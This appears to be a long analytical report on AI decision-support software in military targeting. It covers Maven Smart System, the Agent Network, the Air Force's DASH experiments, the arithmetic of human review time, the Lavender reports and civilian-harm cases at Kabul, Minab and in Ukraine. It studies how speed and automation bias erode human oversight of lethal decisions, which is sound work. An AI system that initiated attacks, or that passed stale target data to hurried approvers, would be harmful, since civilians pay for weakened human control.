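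Long lists make errors harder to catch, even when the lists are complete. *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement*, a 2025 paper on aircraft like the CCA, warns that a pilot in combat could overlook one civilian aircraft wrongly tagged as a threat in a list that arrives quickly. A display could help by showing which sensor supports each label and whether a second source confirms it, though the pilot would need time to read it.

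### Time, warnings, training and a second reviewer

More time helps people only if they can use it to learn something. Holbrook's participants could look at the final image for as long as they liked, and they gave their own answer before they got the robot's. They still reversed most of their answers when the robot's answer differed.

Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people deliberate before they see the machine's advice, or showing the advice only on request. They cite a study in which such measures reduced overtrust, but the task in that study was planning healthy meals. Even if it doesn't reduce overtrust, asking people for their own answer first records every disagreement between person and machine, so an armed force can later find out which was right.

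Rest may matter as much as time. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, a 2025 study of people searching for undersea threats, found that software that pointed out possible targets did not improve the performance of alert participants, but with it their detection did not get worse as they tired. Tired participants did become more confident in their false alarms, and a confident operator is less likely to ask for a second look.

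Warnings about a system's reliability can influence trained people. West Point cadets changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of rounds when they believed that the adviser had been extensively tested and in 4.6 per cent when they believed that testing was still under way. This information made almost no difference to comparable civilians. The cadets' response was sensible, but it could not have improved their results, because even the adviser described as well tested was right or wrong at random. Displaying a system's uncertainty helps only if the figures are accurate. The confidence scores of the Air Force's experimental missile detector were far higher than its accuracy, so an operator who trusted them would have been worse off than one who never saw them.

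Explanations carry a similar risk. More detailed ones made the Israeli participants more willing to accept the machine's advice and, according to the abstract, promoted more thoughtful evaluation. Neither published summary includes the more important result, which is whether the added detail also helped participants reject bad targets. Researchers could test this by attaching equally fluent explanations to right and wrong recommendations and counting how many of each people approve.

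The evidence for training operators on a system's failures is stronger, though mostly indirect. In the nine-country survey, people who knew the most about AI changed their answers least often, although those who knew a little changed them most often. Among the radiologists, wrong suggestions lowered accuracy by about 37 percentage points for the very experienced and 60 for the inexperienced. Because an unbroken run of correct advice builds trust, training that never includes a wrong recommendation may do harm. Airport security managers counter this by inserting fake images of weapons into X-ray scans during normal work. Armed forces could similarly insert known errors into simulated missions, which would keep operators alert and measure how many errors each one catches.

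The Center for Security and Emerging Technology's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* recommends qualification standards for how well users understand a system. It also notes that interfaces contribute to automation bias even among highly trained airline pilots, so an air force can't rely on training to make up for a misleading interface. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* found that people who had worked with a biased program kept making its characteristic errors after the researchers withdrew it. Operators who learn target recognition from the software may have no independent standard to check it against.

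A second reviewer could help a great deal if the two people judge separately. If each rejects 80 per cent of false positives and 5 per cent of real targets, and an attack needs both approvals, about 17 real targets and two false positives would remain on the example road, a precision of 90 per cent. This assumes their mistakes are unrelated. The benefit could be far smaller if the second reviewer sees the same screen and knows that the first has approved. The cadets changed their answers about as often for a human adviser as for an algorithm, so a colleague's opinion can sway people too. The second reviewer should therefore work from different information and answer before hearing the first verdict. None of these studies tested this for strikes, and it would double the staff needed for target checking, a task that already limits how many drones one person can direct.

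### Command over a whole mission

Some researchers conclude that it is a mistake to look for human control at the moment of firing. Hepworth and colleagues propose *meaningful human command*, modelled on mission command, the philosophy most Western armies say they follow. Subordinates choose their own methods within the commander's intent. An autonomous weapon would do the same, and the commander would answer for the mission as a whole.

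A practical argument for the proposal is that a staff may have hours before launch to study the area, consult lawyers and read the weapon's test results, while an operator approving a shot may have seconds. Decisions made in advance also still apply if jamming cuts the drone's link. Hepworth and colleagues discuss Devitt's earlier version of the idea, which borrowed from the advance directives patients use to specify their care in case they can no longer speak for themselves. A commander could similarly specify what a drone must do if it loses its link or finds more people near the target than expected.

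The comparison with human subordinates has an important weakness, which Hepworth and colleagues partly recognise. They reproduce an assessment of which principles of mission command can apply to a machine: competence and the acceptance of risk can, mutual trust can't, and shared understanding, the commander's intent and disciplined initiative can only in some contexts. An officer can tell a good lieutenant to "avoid harming the village" because the lieutenant will understand what a wedding party coming down the road means. For a drone, somebody has to turn that order into things its sensors can detect.

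The main objection is that command over a mission weakens responsibility. Hepworth and colleagues reply that human decisions always lead to the use of a weapon, so there is always a chain of responsibility. Somebody did choose to launch, but perhaps no one in the chain foresaw, or could have foreseen, the death of a particular family. A lieutenant who commits a crime can stand trial alongside a superior who ordered it. If a machine attacks the wrong people, only the commander and others further from the event could stand trial, and each may have acted reasonably on what they knew.

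Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, argued that an interface can become a "moral buffer" that lets people feel less responsible for the harm they cause. She was writing about people who made individual decisions with a computer's help, but her warning seems to apply more strongly to someone who approves a six-hour mission and never sees a target. The legal standard is unsettled even for individual decisions. The Cove noted in 2026 that Australia's main doctrines on targeting and the law of armed conflict do not settle what standard a soldier must meet when a recommendation comes from AI.

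Assessing a commander's control over the whole mission is a sound addition to requiring approval at the moment of firing, but generally a poor replacement for it. A commander can determine in advance that a stretch of open sea contains no civilian radars, but not whether a particular soldier will surrender. Where conditions can change like that, a late check by someone with fresh information can still prevent a wrongful attack, even if such checks catch fewer errors than their supporters assume. Where a commander does rely on decisions made beforehand, responsibility would be easier to assign if the order recorded the area, hours, targets and accepted error rate, because investigators could compare that record with what the weapon did.

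## How AI changes the pace of targeting decisions

The reviewers in those experiments judged one recommendation at a time, but software in a headquarters can now produce recommendations faster than anyone can read them. This kind of software, called a *decision-support system*, finds possible targets in incoming data, ranks them and matches each one to a weapon that could strike it. A person then decides whether to attack, and a crew or a drone carries out the order.

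### Maven Smart System, step by step

The main American example is Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir supplies to the Pentagon. It grew out of Project Maven. In the 2024 figures, Project Maven's recognition software found tanks less reliably than soldiers did. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reconstructs the system's workflow from public demonstrations, press reports and unpublished Palantir documents.

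The system first combines data on one map. In 2024, US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, used 179 data sources. Recognition programs put a box around each possible target in drone or satellite footage, and an analyst checks the label. When a user selects a target, the software proposes aircraft and other weapons that could strike it and compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel. The user picks an option, orders the strike from the same screen and watches the result on video.

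Staff used to move each detection by hand through eight or nine separate systems. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, said that people spent 97 per cent of their time collecting data and 3 per cent analysing it. Much of the gain in speed therefore comes from removing clerical work.

An armed force has to choose how to use the time AI saves. Suppose an analyst spends 100 minutes on each target, only three of them on analysis. If software removes the other 97 minutes of work, the analyst could study each target for much longer, or could process 33 targets in 100 minutes with the same three minutes of analysis for each. The second option produces many more strikes, but the targets are checked no more carefully than before.

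A third choice is to use fewer people. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a US Army corps using Maven had about 20 people in its targeting cell. According to an assessment that CSIS cites, they matched the performance of a cell from the 2003 Iraq war that was supported by more than 2,000 staff. The comparison concerns efficiency, so it doesn't show whether 20 people would catch as many mistakes as 2,000.

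Users can also ask the system questions in ordinary language through a large language model. An unnamed official told the journalist Katrina Manson that such models had made targeting five times as fast, on top of a tenfold gain from image recognition. The model came from the AI company Anthropic. In 2026 the Pentagon told its suppliers to remove Anthropic's software after the company refused to drop its restrictions on fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. A replacement model may make errors that users have not learned to expect.

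### How a target reaches a drone

The crew of an aircraft or a remotely piloted drone receives the output of a decision-support system as an order, and can look at the target and question it. With a Collaborative Combat Aircraft, only the pilot directing it could question a target from headquarters, and that pilot might see the target just as a symbol.

Palantir's Maven system is not yet suited to directing large groups of drones. In CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026), Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande explain that it shows intelligence about the enemy but does not plan missions, keep aircraft out of each other's way or direct thousands of drones in real time. Ukraine, which flies around 400 types of drone, has a system called Delta that comes closer to doing this, but a typical Ukrainian strike still takes three to six people.

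Bondar and Mande argue that the Pentagon should count this kind of software as an autonomous weapon once it can select targets and order attacks without a person. The drone that receives the coordinates may be simple, so a definition that covers only the drone would miss the software that selects the target. Their argument is convincing for software that can send the order itself. But they would include any software agent whose actions can lead to a kill, which could cover a program that schedules fuel deliveries. As long as a person really decides on each target, the existing category of semi-autonomous systems seems adequate.

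### The Agent Network

The Department of War's June 2026 announcement, *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, describes a further step, in which AI agents (programs that carry out tasks by themselves) continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present options to commanders "within seconds". Palantir and a smaller company, Lumbra, supply the technology. The agents scan without waiting for a request, while work in Maven usually starts with an analyst looking at something.

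The Department of War promises rigorous testing and says that the network "does not autonomously select or strike targets". That is true if selecting means making the final choice, but if agents find 300 possible targets and show a commander the five they rank highest, they have done most of the selecting in the usual sense. Tucker (2026) reported in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* that concerns about the power and governance of such agents persisted.

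### Speed in the war with Iran

The war with Iran was the first large test of Maven. CSIS credits it with helping US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what was possible before. In May, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told Congress that Maven and a related data platform had enabled strikes on more than 13,000 targets and cut targeting times "from days into seconds" (Stanley (2026), in *Written Statement for the Record*). He also said that synchronising targeting in the region now took hours instead of weeks.

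The "seconds" and "hours" figures presumably describe different tasks. Software can list options in seconds, while coordinating a strike with other units still takes hours. Neither figure measures how long a person spent checking a target. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, head of Central Command, made a similar claim about seconds in March and added that humans would always make the final decision.

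It is also unclear how many of the 13,000 targets the software proposed. Washington Examiner's *Understanding the Pentagon's push to become an 'AI-first fighting force'* relays a Washington Post report that Maven, working with Anthropic's model, suggested hundreds. American planners had studied Iran for decades, so many of the first day's targets were probably on a list before the war began, and Maven may have done more to schedule those strikes than to find the targets. Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026) reported in April that the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance in the war.

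The Maven Smart System had about 20,000 users in May 2025 and more than 100,000 by September 2026 (Harper, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, 2026). Not all of them choose targets, since the Pentagon also uses Maven for logistics and budgets (Defense One, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*, 2026).

### The DASH experiments

The US Air Force has published more about the quality of machine-made plans than about the quality of Maven's targets. Its Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH) brings companies together with battle managers, the officers and enlisted personnel who direct aircraft during a fight. The companies' developers watch the battle managers work, write software over about two weeks and test it in simulated combat.

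In the first DASH, in April 2025, battle managers ran one scenario with their normal tools and then a similar one with prototype software, ExecutiveGov reported. The Air Force said the software made planning seven times as fast without adding mistakes. Some of that gain could have come from practice, because the participants used the prototypes second.

The second experiment, that summer, dealt with one step, choosing the best available weapon for a target that somebody had already identified. People produced three plans in about 16 minutes, while the software produced ten in about eight seconds. That is 400 times as many plans per minute, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the program, gave a much lower figure, 16 times as fast, according to Collins's *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into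 Battle Management* (2026). He may have been comparing times for a whole task, including the people's part in it, but that is a guess.

Not all of the plans would have worked. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Major General Robert Claude, a Space Force officer on the project, gives the example of the software choosing a weapon with an infrared sensor without allowing for cloud. The weapon would otherwise seem suited to the target, so a reviewer would catch the mistake only by checking the weather. The official account, the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), rates the software as accurate as people. It reports that 70 per cent of one program's recommendations were valid, and that a single adjustment would have raised this above 90 per cent.

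The third experiment, in September 2025, produced the most favourable result for the programs. Participants from the United States, Canada and Britain planned responses to harder problems, such as protecting a disabled ship. They took about 19 minutes, and evaluators judged 48 per cent of their plans workable. The best program took less than a minute, and 97 per cent of its plans were workable, according to Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*.

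| Experiment | Task | Software | People without it | Judged workable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 2, summer 2025 | Match a weapon to a known target | 10 plans in about 8 seconds | 3 plans in about 16 minutes | One program: 70% |
| DASH 3, September 2025 | Plan a response to an unfamiliar problem | Under 1 minute | About 19 minutes | Best program: 97%; people: 48% |
| MASH, May 2026 | Identify, match and plan in sequence | 5 or 6 taskings an hour, by one officer's account | 1 tasking in 50–60 minutes | Analysis still under way |

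Ohlund warned against reading too much into the gap between 97 and 48 per cent. He told Breaking Defense, in *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026), that the organisers had deliberately put people under stress and given them tasks outside their training. One participant had two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of briefing documents, parts of which the human planners forgot. The company with the best program had reformatted every spreadsheet in advance so that its software could read them. None of the tools was ready for operational use, and drawing up options is only one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model of planning.

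The 97 per cent is also the score of the best of several programs, while the 48 per cent seems to describe the human plans as a whole. The test largely left out the problem from the summer, because the simulation could not fully include weather and staff had to introduce it by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed. A program could therefore score 97 per cent in the test and still send an infrared weapon into cloud.

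A larger experiment in May 2026, MASH, linked three programs from different companies. The first categorised what the sensors had found, the second matched weapons or other capabilities to it, and the third wrote the plans. One captain said his team could now finish a task that had taken nearly an hour and have time for five more, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools in latest battle management* (2026). Linking programs also compounds their errors. If each of three programs is right 90 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, all three are right in only about 73 per cent of cases (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9).

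Another DASH experiment followed in July 2026, with a Space Force officer leading the crew. ExecutiveGov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* focuses on teamwork and a government-owned program that lets competing companies' tools run together.

The published scores measure whether a plan would work militarily. A plan to destroy a school with the right bomb in the right weather could count as workable, because the second experiment started with a target already chosen. These results are good evidence that software can speed up planning, but they don't show that it can speed up checking whether a target is lawful.

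### The arithmetic of approval

If software proposes targets faster and the number of approvers stays the same, each target gets less attention:

time per target = number of approvers × 60 minutes / proposed targets per hour

If an AI system proposes 60 targets an hour, a single approver has one minute to review each. At 180 an hour, the approver has 20 seconds. Spending five minutes on each target at that rate would require 15 approvers working continuously.

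| Proposals per hour | Time for each, with one approver | Approvers needed for five minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 5 minutes | 1 |
| 60 | 1 minute | 5 |
| 180 | 20 seconds | 15 |
| 6,000 | 0.6 seconds | 500 |

The last row is plausible. In the second DASH experiment, two companies' programs each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. Nobody can read 300 plans for one strike, so the software has to rank them and the person sees the top few.

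The table also assumes that approvers work without pause. Keeping them busy no more than 70 per cent of the time, the threshold from the Navy missile experiment, would require 22 approvers instead of 15.

The reported pace on the first day in Iran was 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Reviewing each target for five minutes would take about 83 hours of work, which 11 people could do in eight-hour shifts, a small number for a large armed force. After three weeks the campaign settled at 300 to 500 targets a day, which half as many people could have reviewed. A campaign of this size therefore doesn't require people to approve targets in seconds. If reviews were that short, a more likely reason is that commanders assigned too few people or did not ask for more.

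Target proposals also arrive unevenly. If 180 arrive in one hour and a lone approver spends five minutes on each, the approver will review 12 and leave 168 waiting. Some of those targets will have moved before anyone reviews them. Each escape will look like a drawback of careful checking, while the harm that checking prevents is much harder to see.

### Lavender and the twenty-second review

The best-known claim about very short target reviews concerns Lavender, an Israeli army database program. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported on it for +972 Magazine and Local Call, two Israeli news outlets, citing six unnamed intelligence officers. By their account, Lavender rated residents of Gaza by how likely they were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and early in the war it marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants. One officer said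 he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to confirm that the person was a man. The officers also said a sample check had found the program wrong in about 10 per cent of cases.

The Israeli army denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It described the program as a database for comparing intelligence sources, not a list of people its forces could attack. It added that its rules require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it meets the definitions in international law.

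The dispute is partly about words, since officers can treat a database as a target list whatever the army calls it. On the length of reviews, the officers described what they did and the army described what its rules require, so both accounts could be accurate. Having six sources makes the officers' account more persuasive, but the figure of 20 seconds rests mainly on one officer's estimate. Records of when each officer opened and approved a file would show how long the reviews took, but the army has not published any.

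If the report is right, a shortage of staff is a weak justification for reviewing each name so briefly. Spending five minutes on each of 37,000 names would take about 3,100 hours, or roughly five working weeks for 15 people. Even five minutes is very little time to establish whether a man is a fighter, and checking a face or a voice cannot establish this. As the officer described it, the 20-second review could catch only cases where a woman had been marked by mistake.

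### The targeting doctrine of April 2026

In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its doctrine for joint targeting, the procedures American forces use to decide what to attack. It did not publish the document, but Bloomberg reviewed a copy, and NDTV carried its report. According to Bloomberg, a new chapter on the future of targeting contrasts current systems, in which a person initiates actions, with later ones in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The chapter also states that the speed of war "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

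The same document warns against relying too much on AI output without human oversight and keeps commanders responsible for following the law of war. It calls for clear ethical guidelines but does not provide them. It also includes new material on reducing civilian harm, which appeared weeks after the Pentagon announced an investigation into a strike on a school in the Iranian city of Minab.

A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department "ensures that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. This is consistent with the doctrine, because the official was describing the present and the chapter is about the future. But "critical" and "initiates actions" are both open to interpretation. Initiating an action could mean sending a drone to take a closer look, which would be a sensible use of AI, or launching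 a missile, which would let AI decide to kill.

The difference between approving and monitoring attacks grows with the pace. The approver in the earlier example can properly check 12 of 180 proposals in an hour. The other 168 attacks don't happen if each one needs approval, but they all go ahead without a proper check if the monitor has to object to stop them. With an error rate of one in ten, about 17 of those 168 would be wrong. At a slow pace, moving from approval to monitoring might matter little, since the monitor could check nearly every proposal.

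### Decisions that people make earlier

When the person approving an attack has only seconds to decide, the people who prepared the system have more influence over what it attacks. They decide which kinds of object go on the target list, which data the software may use and how old that data may be. They also set the search area and the confidence score above which a vehicle appears on the screen. In the second DASH experiment, one adjustment to one program would have corrected at least a fifth of its recommendations. An approver reviewing those recommendations one by one could not have had as much effect in the same time.

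Ranking weapons involves similar choices. If a jet with a large bomb can reach a target in six minutes and a drone with a small warhead in 15, software that ranks by time will put the jet first, and a hurried officer will probably accept that ranking. Whoever made time the main criterion has therefore influenced the size of the explosion, perhaps without considering the people who live nearby.

These earlier decisions can be better than late ones because people make them under less time pressure and can consult lawyers and engineers. They can also be less visible, since an engineer who changes a threshold may see this as a technical matter, and the officer who approves a strike may not know about the change. Palantir says that its software does not make lethal decisions and that humans choose and approve targets, according to a Reuters report relayed in tportal's *Pentagon prelomio*. This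 fairly describes the last step, but it explains little about the role of a company that also writes the ranking.

Commanders also choose what to count as success. Gallitelli (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Enabled Military Decision Making Process*, warns against relying on numbers in planning and recalls the "body count" that US defense secretary Robert McNamara used to measure progress in Vietnam. Stanley's 13,000 targets is a similar number. A headquarters that reports targets struck per day has a reason to shorten its reviews. It would have some reason to take care if it also reported how many proposals it rejected and why.

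### When speed is worth having

Fast decisions are easiest to justify in defence against a saturation attack, in which an enemy sends more missiles and drones than people can handle individually. If 40 arrive within five minutes, a single operator has 7.5 seconds for each, which is too little for a careful check. The main danger in such a defence is friendly fire, and the Patriot shootdowns suggest that crews should switch to slower procedures once the attack is over.

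Speed also helps against targets that don't stay in one place for long. If a missile launcher stops for ten minutes to fire, planners who need 16 minutes will miss it. If software does the planning in eight seconds, a person has nearly the whole ten minutes to study the launcher and its surroundings. This is the best argument for decision-support systems, because the time they save could go into checking. Some targeting experts suggested to Bloomberg that software could also do part of the checking, by automatically comparing each target with public sources such as Google Maps and sending anything odd to a person.

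A strike on a fixed target, such as a depot or a headquarters, can usually wait a day with little military disadvantage. The delay gives analysts time to find out whether the building's use has changed since the last photograph. Even a short wait can also bring new evidence, for example that a convoy is carrying families.

The risk of escalation is another reason to slow targeting decisions. In a crisis between two nuclear powers, a government may need hours to learn whether an attack on one of its ships was deliberate. If both sides use software that proposes a response within seconds, commanders will feel pressure to act before their governments understand what happened. The side that strikes first may gain from speed, but both sides lose if the crisis becomes a war that neither wanted.

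A sensible policy would set the minimum review time by the kind of target. Incoming missiles need none, the review of a mobile launcher might last as long as the launcher stays in view, and a fixed building could require an hour and a second source. Software that records when someone opens a target file and when someone approves it could enforce these times cheaply. The Pentagon has announced how quickly its tools produce options but no minimum time for judging them.

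## What is known about civilian harm

No government or research group appears to have published a count of the civilians killed by autonomous weapons. Investigators can often establish that a strike killed civilians, and sometimes who fired, but they seldom learn whether a person or software chose the target. In the best-documented recent cases, people chose or approved the target, so those cases are better evidence about human control than about autonomy.

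### Why the cause is hard to establish

Investigators can identify a missile from its fragments, which narrows down who fired it, but the fragments don't show how it found its target. A drone leaves the same wreckage whether a pilot steered it or it steered itself. The drone's data could show which, but the force that launched it usually holds the only copy.

Decision-support software leaves no trace at the scene of a strike. In February 2024, American aircraft struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria, and a US Central Command official later said that recognition software had helped to find targets for those strikes. One of the strikes killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. There seems to be no public record of whether software proposed the target of that strike. Central Command might also struggle to determine this, because an officer may choose a target after seeing it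 in a software-generated list, an old file and a drone video, without recording which of them led to the decision.

### Kabul, 29 August 2021

During the American evacuation of Afghanistan, an MQ-9 Reaper fired a missile at a white Toyota in Kabul and killed ten civilians, seven of them children. Three days earlier a suicide bomber had killed 13 US service members at the airport. The people directing the Reaper believed that the Toyota's driver, Zemari Ahmadi, was preparing another attack. He worked for an American aid organisation, and the containers he had loaded into the car held water.

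The Americans had watched the car for about eight hours. The Pentagon at first defended the strike, then admitted the mistake almost three weeks later, after journalists had retraced Ahmadi's day. Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, found no violation of the law. He blamed poor communication and confirmation bias, the habit of reading new evidence as support for what one already believes. He reported that the video showed a child at the site about two minutes before the launch, although a viewer could easily miss the child in real time.

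People made all the errors in this strike. Long observation did not help, because the watchers interpreted each ordinary errand to fit their initial assumption. Said recommended assigning someone in the strike cell to challenge such assumptions. Experiments on automation bias also suggest using a separate second reviewer in this way.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran. The school had 403 pupils and stood on the edge of a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, whose naval division was high on the American target list. A week later neither country had claimed the strike, and an Israeli military spokesperson knew of no Israeli strikes in the area, according to Human Rights Watch's *Investigate Iran School Attack as a War Crime* (2026).

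The evidence that the United States struck the school is now strong, although Washington has not accepted responsibility. Within days, American investigators thought US forces were likely responsible, two US officials told Reuters (Stewart and Ali, *Pentagon believes U.S. struck Iran girls elementary school, killing 150*). In May, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, linked the impact to an American attack in testimony to the House of Representatives, according to ABC Color's *Minab sigue de duelo nueve meses después del ataque* (2026). A Bloomberg investigation, published in September by the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), identifies the weapons as two Tomahawk cruise missiles. Because a Tomahawk on such a mission flies to a location that people have chosen, the open question about AI is how the school came to be on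 the target list.

Estimates of the death toll from the Minab school strike range from about 150 to 180. In March, Iranian officials claimed as many as 180 dead. In April, the prosecutor in Minab gave a final toll of 156, including 120 pupils, as *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) reports. Iranian state media reported 168 dead, and Bloomberg counts more than 150, at least 123 of them children. *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* (Fox News, 2026) quoted a journalist who objected that every figure came from the Iranian government. *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike* (2026) describes how the research group Airwars has since compiled the names and ages of the dead from open sources. That record makes the lower figures more credible than the early claims, though no count is definitive.

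The most detailed account of the causes comes from unnamed officials in the Pentagon's investigation, whom Bloomberg interviewed. Years earlier, American intelligence had listed the whole site as a military compound. By 2017, satellite images showed walls and entrances separating the school from the base, and a 2018 image showed brightly painted walls and play markings on the ground. One analyst noticed changes in 2019 but logged them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. The site therefore went into Maven Smart System with its old label and appeared among the system's recommended targets for the first day. Orders for an overwhelming opening attack had left less time to finalise targets, and Maven had cut the work on target lists from hours to minutes.

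### What AI did at Minab

The officials said that some Central Command personnel relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. It is unclear why they expected this. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

If the officials are right, this was an error of omission. Nobody has published evidence that an image-recognition program mistook the school for a barracks, or that a missile was launched without human approval. Staff working by hand from the same database could have made the same mistake. But they would have spent longer on the list and more of them would have handled the file, so someone would have been more likely to ask when the last photograph was taken.

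After the strike, Palantir added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. An unnamed person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the function had already caught some anomalies. The account includes no error rates, but it suggests that software could have done the check that its users wrongly assumed it was doing.

The UN's fact-finding mission on Iran reached a harsher conclusion on 17 September, finding reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was an indiscriminate attack and a war crime. According to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, the experts concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, which rules out a stray missile. They also found that the United States had acted on inadequately verified intelligence that a senior commander was at the site, and knew there was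 a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object (The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*). The US State Department said it gave the report no credibility.

The two accounts are hard to reconcile. Bloomberg's sources describe an old label that nobody corrected, while the mission describes a belief about a particular man's whereabouts, which would normally rest on recent intelligence. Both could be true, since news of a commander's visit would seem plausible to anyone who thought the building was a headquarters. The difference matters for responsibility because, if the warnings stayed in an unconnected system, the people who approved the strike may not have known of the risk, even though their organisation had the warnings on record.

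The Pentagon could settle much of this but had published nothing by 27 November. It opened a formal investigation in March under a general from outside Central Command, and officials told Bloomberg that the work had been nearly complete for months. In July CNN reported that a review of the intelligence behind the strike had been delayed, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. In October, advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth indicated that the report on the strike would stay private until after the November elections at the earliest (The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*). The House committee's draft defense policy bill would require the Pentagon to give the committee the final report within 30 days of completion, and the Senate's draft has similar language.

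### Short-range drones in Ukraine

The largest body of evidence on drones and civilians concerns small drones that a person steers by live video. The UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine verified that short-range drones killed 395 civilians and injured 2,635 between February 2022 and April 2025, mostly in territory under Ukrainian control. In all of 2025, the mission counted 577 killed and 3,288 injured, more than twice the total for 2024.

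These counts include every civilian casualty from such drones, whether or not the operator meant to hit a civilian. A separate UN body, the Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine, examined intent and concluded in May 2025 that Russian forces had systematically attacked civilians with drones in and around Kherson. It found that operators had chased people on foot, on bicycles and in cars, and had struck ambulances. It concluded that the attacks were war crimes and the crime against humanity of murder. The commission relied on interviews with residents and on hundreds of videos, many of which had appeared on Russian Telegram channels. In October 2025 it extended its findings to more than 300 kilometres along the Dnipro river. It could not reach conclusions about Russian allegations of similar Ukrainian attacks, partly because it had no access to the occupied areas.

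A person's control over a weapon protects civilians only if that person has accurate information and wants to spare them. The operators around Kherson could see whom they were attacking. The monitoring mission noted that the cameras on short-range drones should generally let operators distinguish civilians from soldiers with more certainty. In Kabul, people with good video misunderstood what they saw, and at Minab, people approved a target based on a false record.

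These cases don't show that autonomous drones would have done better. An operator who wants to kill a cyclist can mark the cyclist for terminal guidance, and the software will finish the attack. In Kabul, a classifier would have recognised the car as a white Toyota. The mistake was about what the driver was doing, which is the kind of judgment that recognition software handles worst. A Tomahawk that compared its target with a stored image would have found the Minab building where the planners expected it, so the check would not have prevented the strike.

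### The case that autonomy could reduce harm

Supporters of autonomy point to how badly people behave in war and argue that software would not take revenge for a dead friend. Ronald Arkin cites a 2006 US Army survey in Iraq in which only 47 per cent of soldiers and 38 per cent of marines agreed that non-combatants deserved dignity and respect. In 2018, the US government told a UN meeting in Geneva that autonomous functions could also make commanders more aware of civilians near a target, reduce the need to fire quickly in self-defence and allow munitions to disarm themselves.

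One reply to the argument about emotion is that machines lack compassion as well as anger. A soldier may refuse an order to fire on a crowd, as Human Rights Watch has argued, while a machine will carry it out. Replacing the drone operators in Kherson with software would have removed individual cruelty, but if the attacks were systematic, as the commission found, it would also have removed anyone who might have refused to take part.

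Hours of drone video did not guarantee safer strikes in Afghanistan, although longer observation should help prevent civilian harm. Larry Lewis of the Center for Naval Analyses, an American research organisation, studied classified data on air strikes there from mid-2010 to mid-2011. He found that strikes by remotely piloted drones were ten times as likely to cause civilian casualties as strikes by crewed aircraft. The two kinds of aircraft may have had different missions, so the drones' cameras weren't necessarily the cause.

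An automatic abort is the most promising of these ideas because a false positive wastes a munition, whereas a false positive can kill civilians when the same software chooses targets. Suppose that in 10 of 100 strikes a bystander walks up to the target after approval. Software that detects the bystander 80 per cent of the time would prevent eight harmful strikes. If it also aborted 5 per cent of the other 90 by mistake, the force would waste four or five munitions.

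An enemy who learns the abort rule can protect a missile launcher with mannequins or real civilians, and a commander who loses too many strikes this way may switch the rule off. The rule also works only if the software recognises people who are lying down, sheltering under a roof or sitting in a car, and it would not have saved anyone inside the school.

Autonomy could make each strike less deadly for civilians and still increase total civilian deaths. If it halves the expected number of civilian deaths per strike but makes strikes so cheap that an army carries out three times as many, total deaths rise by half (0.5 × 3 = 1.5). Supporters can answer that the army might otherwise have used artillery, which is often worse for civilians. Nobody has measured the net effect, which depends on what the drones replace.

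### Precautions before and during an attack

American planners estimate civilian harm with a procedure called *collateral damage estimation*. They first check whether the target is valid and what is within range of the explosion. If anything civilian is within range, they try a smaller warhead, a different fuse or another direction of attack. At the last of the procedure's five levels, they estimate casualties from the number of people who normally occupy that type of building by day and by night. If the estimate exceeds a set number, a more senior commander makes the decision.

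The estimate covers the area around a target, so it depends on the target being correctly identified in its file. The people inside a school listed as a Revolutionary Guard building would count as military personnel. The method also can't reliably predict passers-by, so crews look again just before firing.

A drone without a radio link can perform some of these precautions, but only in the form that people gave them before launch.

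| Precaution | Without a radio link |
|---|---|
| Confirm what a building is used for now | People must do it before launch |
| Estimate collateral damage | People must do it before launch, for places where the drone may attack |
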